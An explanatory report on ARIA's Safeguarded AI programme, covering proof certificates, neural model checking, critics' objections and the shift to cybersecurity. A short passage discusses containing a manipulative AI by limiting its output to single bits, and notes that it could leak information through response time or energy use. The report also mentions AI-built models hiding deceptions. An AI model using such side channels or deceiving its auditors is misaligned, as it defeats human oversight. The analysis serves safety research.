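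The method also works when the battery sends signals back to the charger, so that each part's safety depends on the other's. The reasoning avoids circularity because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. If both parts are safe now, their outputs are acceptable, so each part receives an acceptable input and is safe at the next step. The argument moves forward in time, like the proof about the sorting program.

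Another of their rules allows a safety proof for a simple model to carry over to a more detailed one, provided that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one. For example, the detailed model might record a battery's charge to the nearest millivolt, while the simple one uses ten levels. Dalrymple's plan to divide the states of a realistic system into a finite number of regions needs theorems of this kind.

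For systems that change continuously, engineers often want stability, meaning that the system returns to normal after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function can prove this without anyone having to solve the equations. It gives each state a number, which behaves like energy: zero in the normal state and positive in every other. If the energy always falls, the system settles down. A part that receives inputs may gain energy from them, so the certificate has to show instead that

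*rate of change of energy ≤ α(input) − κ(energy),*

where α measures how much the input can add and κ how fast energy drains away.

Two stable parts can still form an unstable whole. A microphone and a loudspeaker are each quiet, but they howl when the microphone picks up the loudspeaker. Suppose that two parts have states *x* and *y*, that each would die away on its own, and that each pushes the other with strength *k*:

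*x′ = −x + ky,  y′ = −y + kx,*

where *x′* and *y′* are rates of change. With *x²* and *y²* as the energies, *x²* changes at a rate of at most *k²y² − x²*, and *y²* at a rate of at most *k²x² − y²*. Adding these shows that the total energy *E* changes at a rate of at most

*−(1 − k²)E.*

The drain removes energy at the rate *E*, and the wiring feeds back *k²E*. Capucci and Myers call this feedback term the "slack" of the wiring. Their condition for stability is that the drain exceeds the slack by an amount that grows with the energy. If *k* is 1/2, the slack is a quarter of the drain, so the whole system is stable. The condition fails if *k* is 2, because the slack is then four times the drain. The system is in fact unstable in that case, since *x* and *y* grow without limit if both start at 1.

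The condition can also fail for a stable system if the energies are poorly chosen. Suppose *x* affects *y*, with *y′ = −y + x*, but *y* does not affect *x*. With *x²* and *y²* as before, the wiring uses up the entire drain and the proof fails. With *x²* and *y²/2*, it uses up only half the drain and the proof succeeds. A checker can use the theory to test whether certificates fit together, but a person or an AI system still has to find ones that do.

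Control theorists already knew that stable systems of this type stay stable when connected in a chain, and Capucci and Myers cite Eduardo Sontag for the result. Their paper adds a framework in which that fact, the rule for Moore machines and similar rules for random systems are closely related, although the Lyapunov functions did not fit the general construction and needed a special one. They cover only the algebra and leave practical software to later work. They plan to extend the framework to supermartingale certificates, and they thank Mirco Giacobbe, whose ARIA project is about those certificates. ARIA had hoped that its grantees would build on one another's work in this way.

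### Uncertainty that is not a single probability

A random part is harder to join to others than a predictable one. When two random machines run side by side without interacting, Capucci and Myers multiply their probabilities, which treats them as independent. Under that assumption, if two power lines each have a 1% chance of failing in a storm, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if a single storm determines whether each line fails, the chance could be as high as 1%. The modeller has to include the storm as another part that feeds into both lines, and the language has to represent the two cases differently.

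String diagrams use boxes for processes and wires for whatever passes between them. Fabio Zanasi of University College London received ARIA money for axiomatic theories of string diagrams for random processes. Such a theory lists the rules for redrawing a diagram without changing its meaning, so that a computer can check whether two diagrams describe the same process. Some redrawings look harmless but change the meaning. For example, if one box tosses a coin and a junction copies the result onto two wires, both wires always carry the same result. Replacing this with two boxes that each toss a coin would make the results match only half the time. Sam Staton's project at Oxford is on categorical probability, the field that studies these rules in general.

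Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, is hard to combine with chance. Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin, and an attacker about whom nothing is known also picks heads or tails. If the attacker has to choose without seeing the coin, the two match with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker sees the coin first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The coin and the attacker are the same in both cases, so the language must record who can observe what as well as list the parts.

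Vanessa Kosoy's project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, uses learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do with limited data, to deal with ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses on the assumption that one of them is true, but the real world is too complicated for any hypothesis to match it exactly. In Kosoy's research agenda, a hypothesis can therefore be a set of probability distributions, much like the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, and an action is scored by its worst expected result over the set.

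The choice of method can change what a controller does. Suppose that holding a reserve of power costs £1 million, that a surge without a reserve costs £5 million, and that the chance of a surge is somewhere between 5% and 30%. An operator who uses the midpoint, 17.5%, expects to lose £875,000 without the reserve and does not buy it, while one who uses the worst case, 30%, expects to lose £1.5 million and does. But someone still has to choose the range of probabilities, and the worst-case rule is sensible only if that range is. If the operator allowed any chance up to 100%, the rule would recommend almost any precaution that cost less than the damage, however unlikely the damage was.

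### Certificates that a neural network learns

The work on certificates has produced the clearest experimental result. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to serve as proof certificates for computer chips. A conventional program checks the certificates, and the chips themselves contain no AI. Giacobbe works at the University of Birmingham and two of his co-authors work at Amazon Web Services. The paper lists Safeguarded AI as one of its funders.

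Model checking determines whether a design satisfies its specification in every possible run, however long. One of the paper's examples is a chip that controls a buffer with room for seven packets of data. The chip repeatedly fills the buffer and then empties it, one packet at a time. The specification requires that the buffer become full infinitely often and empty infinitely often, so that it never gets stuck.

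To prove that the buffer always becomes full again, the certificate gives each state a score, which computer scientists call a ranking function. The score is 8 when the buffer is empty and falls by one at every tick of the chip's clock until it reaches 1, when the buffer is full. It then jumps to 14 and starts to fall again. If the buffer ever stopped becoming full, the score would have to fall at every tick for ever, which is impossible because it is always a whole number between 1 and 14.

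Giacobbe and colleagues find the function in three steps:

- They simulate the chip from random starting points and record which state follows which.
- They train a network *V* to produce the scores. Its penalty for each recorded tick is *max(0, V(next) − V(now) + ε)* in states where the score must fall. In other states ε is zero, so the score may stay level but must not rise. They train until the total penalty is zero.
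- They round the network's weights so that it uses only whole-number arithmetic, then ask a program called a satisfiability solver to find any single tick, among all possible ones, that breaks the rule.

If the solver finds such a tick, the researchers add it to the training data and retrain the network. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate. The solver checks only one tick ahead, but the result covers runs of any length. Only four tasks needed a second round of training.

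The researchers compared their prototype with four existing tools on 194 tasks, with a five-hour limit per task. The prototype completed 180. Of the two academic tools, nuXmv completed 117 and ABC completed 57. Of the two commercial tools, which the paper does not name, one completed 156 and the other none. The prototype needed less than eight minutes per task to match the number that nuXmv completed with five hours per task. The prototype's networks had only two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons.

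The prototype's lead over the better commercial tool comes from only three chip designs. The 194 tasks are larger and smaller versions of ten designs. The prototype solved 36 more tasks than the commercial tool on a delay circuit, a Gray-code counter and a seven-segment display. It solved 12 fewer on the other seven designs, mainly because training got stuck on all ten versions of a video controller. The authors warn that their results may not carry over to other designs.

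On 97% of the tasks in the experiment, checking the network took longer than training it, which complicates the idea that certificates are hard to find but quick to check. Checking a certificate still took far less time than solving the whole problem by conventional methods, which is the comparison the researchers had in mind. But faster AI would not have helped much with these tasks, because the solver's checks took most of the time.

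Requiring a score to always fall is too strict for systems that involve chance, so researchers use supermartingale certificates like the one for the load. Alessandro Abate, who leads an ARIA project at Oxford on certifying AI agents, has worked with Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy on such certificates for a wide class of long-run requirements. Ammann hopes that learned certificates will eventually cover neural networks that control power grids, where nobody could write a certificate by hand. That would be a large step from the experiment, whose chips were digital, finite and free of chance.

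### The definition that the theory was for

The single definition of the language had not appeared by August 2026, more than two years after the first call for proposals, and ARIA still described it as an "intended output". In May, Ammann wrote that the programme aimed to deliver a "reference definition", which would include a formal semantics, operations for combining models, a format that supports version control and a library of theorems about composition. Capucci and Myers's paper would fit into such a library. Ohad Kammar's project at the University of Edinburgh, one of the closed projects, sounds closest to the definition, judging by its title, *Core representation underlying safeguarded AI*.

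The strand has so far produced papers but not a common language. That is normal for two years of mathematics, but it matters more here because ARIA planned for other teams to build on the language's definition. In its February 2025 call for tooling proposals, ARIA asked software developers to implement a language that was still being designed. Their first job was to work out with the theory teams what the software would have to do. After 12 months, ARIA would judge the developers largely on how well they had done this and decide whether to continue. Software teams often work from incomplete requirements, but this is harder when the missing part is a mathematical foundation.

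### Software for storing and auditing proofs

In its call, ARIA asked for a version-control system for models and specifications, with checkers for several kinds of proof, including neural certificates and proofs in Lean 4, a language many mathematicians now use to write machine-checked proofs. ARIA also wanted the software to return a counterexample or a useful explanation when a proof fails.

Ammann has since described a more ambitious design, with AI agents as the main users. Existing proof software stores proofs as text files, because people write them. The new system would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects that an AI agent can search and take apart directly. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different approaches at once. The system would record their failures as well as their successes.

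The database's most distinctive feature is that it would accept a claim only with a valid proof. Ordinary databases already refuse some entries, such as a second customer with the same account number. In Ammann's design, checking a proof and checking a database entry become the same operation. Every theorem in the database would then be true of its model, if the checker and its axioms are sound.

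The load from the earlier example shows what this could catch. Suppose the load starts at level 3, the certificate bounds the probability of failure at 0.78%, and the specification allows 2%. One engineer raises the starting level to 4, which doubles the bound to 1.56%, still within the limit. Meanwhile, another engineer tightens the limit to 1%, which the original design also meets. Ordinary version control would merge the two changes automatically because they affect different lines of the file. But the merged design breaks its specification, since the true probability of failure from level 4 is about 1.47%. Ammann wants the system to refuse the merge and name the requirement that it violates.

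People would still have to judge whether the specifications are the right ones, and the tooling strand includes interfaces for this. These would help experts and AI assistants write models together, help non-mathematicians say what they want, and show auditors hidden assumptions and awkward cases. A good auditing tool would catch a flaw like the one that let the hospital monitor stay silent. Other interfaces would compare live data with the world model and warn people when the two diverge. In its call, ARIA proposed to measure success by asking the programme's other teams whether the interfaces were useful. This is a reasonable test of convenience, but it would not show whether the interfaces help reviewers find errors in a specification.

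When ARIA changed course in late 2025, it widened the toolkit's purpose beyond the original focus on controlling physical systems to include software and hardware verification, systems of several AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Dalrymple also expected AI companies to use the open-source toolkit for training, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests.

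CatColab, a web application from the Topos Institute, shows some of what software built on category theory can already do. Myers is affiliated with the institute, a research organisation, and Ammann's thesis lists CatColab as further reading. Topos Institute's *CatColab* page describes it as a place where anyone can contribute to a shared model in whatever notation they find comfortable. The institute also uses it to try out new mathematics. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described the software as in early alpha that May.

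Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) shows how joining models works in practice. A user makes a small model in which more prey leads to more predators and more predators lead to less prey. To model foxes, rabbits and grass, the user inserts it twice, once with foxes as predators and rabbits as prey, and once with rabbits as predators and grass as prey. CatColab treats the rabbits in both copies as the same species. So far, this works only for the simpler of its modelling languages.

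The release also added Petri nets, in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. For example, a step might remove two hydrogen tokens and one oxygen token and add one water token. CatColab can simulate such a net with or without randomness, and can check whether it can reach certain states from a given start. None of this gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. Differential equations across space, which describe heat and fluids, were still a challenge in July 2026, when *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) discussed how to bring in a separate program that handles them. CatColab therefore covers some of the notations on Ammann's list but is a long way from hosting them all.

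### The social-science teams

Under "sociotechnical integration", ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications and proofs would fit into society. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's views on safety. Suppose that three groups would accept risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The most relaxed group could raise the average, about 1 in 2,700, by exaggerating the risk it would accept, but it could not raise the median, 1 in 10,000. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation over specifications, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law, and Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations leads one on how organisations that develop advanced AI could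 use AI in their own governance. In the sixth team, Giacobbe, Pascal Berrang and Yang Zhang look for ways to verify an AI system's safety without exposing private information, which rival developers would need to check each other's certificates.

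## Can a mathematical guarantee cover the physical world?

A proof certificate shows that a system is safe in a world model. It protects people only if the model is close enough to reality and the specification rules out the right things. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can meet these conditions where AI would be most dangerous. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) mainly answered Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson had written an essay on the limits of formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann argued that the approach deserved serious investment, without claiming that it would succeed.

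### When the world model is wrong

Dickson wrote, in a passage that Ammann quotes, that proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified representations of it. His example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but none for the descent itself or for what would happen if a transistor was defective. Hatfield-Dodds complained that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

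The load from the earlier example shows how much a small mismatch can cost. With a 1/3 chance of a rise at each step, the certificate bounded the risk of failure at 0.78%. If the true chance is 0.4, the expected score grows by 10% at every step instead of staying level, and the bound no longer follows. The real risk is

*(1.5^3 − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1) = 4.2%,*

where 1.5 is the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise. The checker made no mistake. It confirmed a true theorem about a different load.

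Ammann replies that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A "sound overapproximation" allows everything the real system might do, and possibly more. For example, a model which says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. In the case of the load, the engineers might admit that the chance of a rise could be anything from 1/3 to 0.4. The old certificate fails for most of that range, but a flatter one works:

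*V(x) = 1.5^(x−10)*

If *p* is the chance of a rise, the expected score after one step is

*p × 1.5V(x) + (1 − p) × V(x)/1.5 = (2/3 + 5p/6)V(x),*

which does not exceed V(x) as long as *p* is at most 0.4. The score at level 3 is 1.5^(−7), or 5.9%. The bound is now true again, but the specification allows only 1%, so the operator may not switch the system on.

A cleverer search would not rescue it. The function *(1.5^x − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1)* is also valid over the whole range and lowers the bound to 4.2%. No certificate can do better, because 4.2% is the actual risk when *p* is 0.4. The more uncertainty the engineers admit, the weaker the best possible guarantee becomes:

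| Highest chance of a rise that the model allows | Lowest bound that any certificate can prove |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.68% |
| 0.35 | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.2% |
| 0.45 | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 30% |

The engineers can restore the guarantee with a larger safety margin. If they allow for a chance of 0.4, they need equipment that fails at level 14 instead of level 10, which lowers the worst-case risk to 0.8%.

The engineers also have to get the range, usually from measurements. The 1% limit holds only while the chance of a rise is below about 0.346. If a third of the observed steps were rises, the engineers would need about 3,500 steps to be 95% confident that the chance is below that threshold. So the proof still depends on a finite sample, which was Dalrymple's complaint about testing, but it needs a smaller one. Establishing the same limit by repeatedly running the system to the end would take about 1,800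 runs, or 16,000 steps. Either result holds only while the load behaves as it did during the measurements.

A range of probabilities is no help if the model has the wrong structure, for example if the load can sometimes jump two levels at once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to account for such errors. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe for *n* steps in the model. Then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least

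*(1 − ε)^n.*

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To get 99% for 1,000 steps, the engineers would need an ε of about one in 100,000. No certificate establishes ε, so people have to estimate it, and over a long period their estimate may matter more than anything in the proof.

Ammann would therefore add a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved how large the error in this approximation was, but a monitor could have detected a serious error.

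Small errors are harder to catch in time. If the true chance of a rise is 0.4, the load reaches one end or the other after about 13 steps on average, rising about five times where the model predicts four. A monitor needs well over a hundred steps to detect that difference with any confidence. That would take many runs, and the equipment might fail in one of them.

One critic, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, commented under Ammann's reply that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", which suggests more than the proof establishes. But combining a proof with monitoring makes sense as engineering, because the proof depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds.

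Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but the result of a test on the real system also depends on facts that nobody thought to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That does not follow so easily, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof needs one that covers every plan, in a form that people can audit and a checker can handle.

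Some researchers hope to learn such models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models with measurable error, which agents would refine as they interact with their surroundings. However, Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, since errors in observation, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

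### When nobody can define harm

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. If this means advice that turns out to be harmful, the world model has to predict what each user will do with it. If it means advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, someone has to find a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

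Designers can use a measurable substitute instead, but one that works in ordinary conditions may fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification for a power grid counts only blackouts of more than a minute, a controller can satisfy it while cutting people off for 59 seconds at a time. The more thoroughly an AI system searches for controllers, the more likely it is to find one like this.

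Designers also cannot simply infer the specification from human behaviour, because even unlimited data often fits more than one specification. A driver who stops at every red light may want to avoid accidents or may want to avoid fines. The two motives lead to the same behaviour until the driver reaches a junction with a camera but no other traffic.

Ammann proposes specifying less. The designers would list the states that the system must never enter and write a separate requirement for what it should achieve. They could require that a transformer not overheat, for example, without defining human welfare. Specifying the whole system rather than its parts can also help. Defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels is very hard, but stating that a car must not hit one is much easier.

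A mathematical guarantee works where danger corresponds to something instruments can measure, such as temperature, voltage or distance. It helps much less with a medical adviser or a chatbot. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short survey of the field, notes that the approach requires researchers to "solve ontology", that is, to decide what kinds of things the model contains and how they correspond to things in the world.

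### Viruses and people

The sharpest dispute is about machines that synthesise DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should require a proof of safety before making anything. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

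Ammann thinks a much easier calculation than simulating a body would be enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of membrane with a radius of only about 100 nanometres. If the virus had 10 proteins and the cells had 2,000, there would be 20,000 comparisons.

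Ammann admits that the test, which would err on the side of caution, would also block some useful gene therapies. She therefore suggests stockpiling antibodies against the suspicious proteins and refusing synthesis only when no antibody can neutralise the protein. She concedes that all this is beyond current capabilities. Even if the approach worked, it would cover only one route to harm. The DNA screening specification that Dalrymple and colleagues give also covers toxic chemicals and other harmful substances, which need not enter cells the way a virus does.

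Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, said that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This turns a question about biology into one about software and hardware, which engineers know how to specify. But the proof would not establish whether the board chose well. The proposal also falls short of the position paper Omohundro co-wrote, which calls for an AI system that can verify the risk of a given sequence.

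Human behaviour raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle it as they do other uncertainty, by having the world model allow a set of possible behaviours. This has the same drawback as in the table above, because few useful systems will pass if the set includes everything a person might conceivably do.

Large groups are easier to model. Suppose that each of a million households has a 1% chance of running its kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. About 10,000 kettles will be on, and the chance of more than 10,500 is less than one in a million. But if half of the households are watching the same football match, their kettle use is no longer independent at half-time, and the model has to include the match. Ammann accepts this limit and considers the approach suitable for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. She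 does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual people in ways that averages cannot capture.

She also wants it to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate anyone who talks to them. One reader asked how she would put a safe limit on human psychology. Her scheme, like Dalrymple's, releases either a provably unique answer or nothing, so each reply conveys at most one bit of information. Even so, 30 replies can distinguish between more than a billion messages. Another reader took the safety assumption to be that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number N of bits, so people would stop using the system after N answers. That reader warned that nobody knows N, and that the system might leak more information through its response time or energy use.

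The critic from the workshop was frustrated that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood fields when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for near-future AI in general when arguing for its importance. Ammann replies in effect that many narrow uses could add up, because secure power, water and software would leave a hostile AI with less to attack. That is a reason to fund the work, but on this argument guaranteed safe AI would strengthen defences rather than make most AI systems safe.

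### Neural networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far too large for formal verification tools. The usual simplification is to treat a computer's numbers as real numbers, but this makes any conclusions irrelevant because it ignores rounding. For example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 in standard double-precision arithmetic, but 1 with real numbers. Giacobbe and colleagues avoided this problem by using whole-number arithmetic, but their networks had only a handful of neurons.

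Ammann largely agrees and says this was never the plan. The large AI system proposes an answer, and the proof is about the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. A program can use the rules to reject an illegal move without analysing why the player chose it.

This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. A chess program has an exact record of where the pieces are, but a robot usually has to rely on a neural network to interpret images from a camera. If the network fails to detect a child, the checker will approve a movement that is safe only in an empty room. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI systems that act physically, makes the general point that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong or an action does not have its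 modelled effect. The designers can include the network's error rate in the world model, but they have to measure it, and it may change with the lighting.

One reader asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work AI systems could still do if they could act only where someone can verify that their answers are correct and unique. Dalrymple's argument that rivals might agree to wait depended on that fraction, which he estimated would be 16.9% if the programme succeeded. Someone who thinks the fraction is closer to 1% has little reason to expect rivals to wait.

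### Will it come in time?

Building all these models by hand would take far too long, so the plan depends on help from AI. Ammann pointed out that AI systems had raised their success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for formal mathematics, from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson objected that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process", in modelling and specification, and that if these required superintelligence, help would arrive too late. He did not dispute that AI would get better at proofs.

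Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a world model, find contradictions and produce surprising counterexamples, much as existing assistants help programmers. People would still audit the result, because a model built entirely by an AI system could contain that system's mistakes or deceptions. She intends the approach for a limited period when AI systems are dangerous enough to need containment but cannot yet discover new physics that the world model leaves out. The length of that period is unknown, and it may be short if AI improves quickly.

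The critic from the workshop called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would test the approach.

Evidence since then mostly supports Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but says that they "remain challenging to construct". *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote syntactically correct formal models of plans, but it remained unclear whether the models had the intended meaning. A proof checker can instantly and reliably check every proof an AI system attempts, but no comparable tool exists for checking a model of a hospital ward.

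### Where the objections matter least and most

The objections are weakest for software with a precise specification, because the world model is then mostly the definition of a programming language, which people wrote themselves. Sometimes the specification already exists too. For example, when an AI system translates a program into another language, the original program can serve as the specification.

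Even so, specifications for software go wrong more often than one might expect. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor and required only that they not both be even, so 3 and 6 would pass although both are divisible by 3. A checker would certify faulty code that met a specification like these, because, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes, a well-typed statement can still express the wrong relation.

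The overall record is better than these cases suggest. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared 188 AI-written specifications with human-written ones for the same programming problems. It found 150 logically equivalent and 169 (90%) correct or defensible. Only three plainly contradicted the problem. These were short exercises with clear descriptions, and most real programs have no reference specification for comparison. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but software can help by showing the user specific cases to judge. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time when they used a tool that presented examples to approve or reject, compared with 40% without it.

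A guarantee about software also depends on the physical machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Users also have to know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann would rely on cryptography and tamper-resistant chips for this. These problems are hard, but engineers can describe a chip far more completely than a city.

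ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* lists possible applications that range from software verification and hardware security to the control of physical systems and scientific modelling. Cybersecurity, which ARIA has since chosen, is towards the easier end. A power grid is in the middle, because its physics is well understood and its dangers are measurable, but demand depends on people and supply on the weather. The objections are strongest for a household robot or a medical adviser. Their designers would have to model individual people, define harm to them and rely on neural networks to interpret the situation, and an error in any of these could make the proof worthless.

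## Why did the programme turn to cybersecurity?

Between late 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning grant, dropped a planned second round of physical applications and published a new thesis with cybersecurity as its first target. Its reasons were that general-purpose AI models were gaining the skills the grant would have paid for, and that an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The first reason largely justifies cancelling the grant, but the choice of cybersecurity depends more on the second.

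### The grant that ARIA cancelled

ARIA (2025) planned to award the machine-learning money in two stages. It first offered up to five teams a total of £1 million and three and a half months to write full proposals. It would then give £18 million to a single organisation, and teams that had not taken part in the first stage could also apply. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. It had not occurred to him that he could still call the whole thing off. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, he recalled the technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Gur, who was still chief executive.

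Dalrymple said he now expected many of the skills to arrive soon "by default". Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he had predicted. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not to a single surprise.

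This was a good prediction for writing code and proofs. AI companies were going to improve those skills anyway, because customers pay for them, and a small non-profit would have struggled to keep up. But the machine-learning strand was also meant to show that provably safe controllers could outperform ordinary ones, and AI companies have much less reason to train controllers that are easy to prove things about. Dalrymple had said "many" of the skills, not all of them. No strand of the revised programme has demonstrating the performance of provably safe controllers as its main task.

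### What the physical-application teams had done

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped its second round of physical applications. The nine first-round teams, which included researchers from AstraZeneca and the universities of Oxford, Birmingham and York, had been doing preparatory work for gatekeepers in real industries. ARIA let all nine finish their projects and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

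Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead one of the Oxford projects, which is about AI that analyses or automates business processes, such as the steps between receiving an invoice and paying it. According to the University of Oxford, the team models each process as a series of steps with probabilities, then uses PRISM, a set of tools for verifying such models, to evaluate the AI against safety benchmarks.

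Another team, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built a library of mathematical models of how the chains operate. It also identified the uses of Safeguarded AI that looked most promising and is now working with companies to build and test some of them.

A gatekeeper could, for example, check a plan for how much medicine a warehouse should stock. Suppose the warehouse expects one delivery a week, each delivery has an independent 10% chance of failing to arrive, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance of running out in a year. If the warehouse holds enough stock to run out only after four missed deliveries in a row, the chance is about 0.44%. An AI planner might suggest holding one week's less stock, because medicines are expensive to store and eventually expire.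 The warehouse would then run out after three missed deliveries in a row, and the chance would rise to about 4.4%, so the gatekeeper would reject the plan, however much money it saved.

The arithmetic is easy once someone has established the 10% and found out whether one closed factory could stop several deliveries in a row. HASH's interviews and models are meant to establish such facts. Ammann's programme page lists no certificate from the team for a working supply chain. The lack of one fits Dickson's warning that many of the hardest problems come before the proof, and suggests that physical demonstrations would have been slow to arrive in a programme that ends in 2027.

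### Why gatekeepers lost their place

ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second round. It had wanted the physical applications to show developers a safer way to release powerful AI. A gatekeeper gives a customer only a controller for one job, with a certificate, whereas an ordinary chat interface lets anyone ask a model for almost anything. This would have been most useful if developers had kept their most dangerous models off the open market, because gatekeepers would have let them earn money from those models anyway.

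According to Ammann's programme page, rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps a software company find faults in its code can also help a criminal find them. Once such models are widely available, a gatekeeper around one does not stop people from misusing another.

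Ammann gives the political reason in one sentence of the new thesis, writing that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. She does not say how likely consensus had seemed in 2024 or what changed her mind.

Dalrymple's model of two rival developers helps to explain the decision. In the model, a developer should hold back only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too, and developers already selling dangerous capabilities give each other little reason for that confidence. But Dalrymple had also hoped that a successful programme would convince developers that restricted AI could earn more than they thought, which would make an agreement more attractive. ARIA gave up on demonstrating this partly because an agreement looked unlikely, even though the demonstration was one of the few things that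 might have made one more likely.

Verified software avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone else's restraint. A water company that installs a secure firewall benefits even if no other company or country installs one.

### The 2024 and 2026 theses compared

Ammann took over from Dalrymple between February and May 2026. ARIA said she had effectively been running the programme alongside him, and it did not change the theory and tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. The new direction resembles HACMS, Fisher's old DARPA programme, but the change had begun before Fisher became chief executive. Gur approved cancelling the machine-learning grant, and Dalrymple had suggested building a formally verified firewall by November 2025.

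Unlike Dalrymple's, Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. She cites MirrorCode, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Build consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | Make society more resilient by verifying critical software and systems |
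| What the proofs are mainly about | AI controllers in physical settings | Code, chips, control systems and scientific models, many of them AI-made |
| AI that uses the tools | Models that a non-profit would train for the purpose | General-purpose models from AI companies |
| First demonstrations | Power grids, clinical trials, telecoms and similar fields | Cybersecurity |
| Who has to cooperate | Rival developers and governments | The organisations that install the software |

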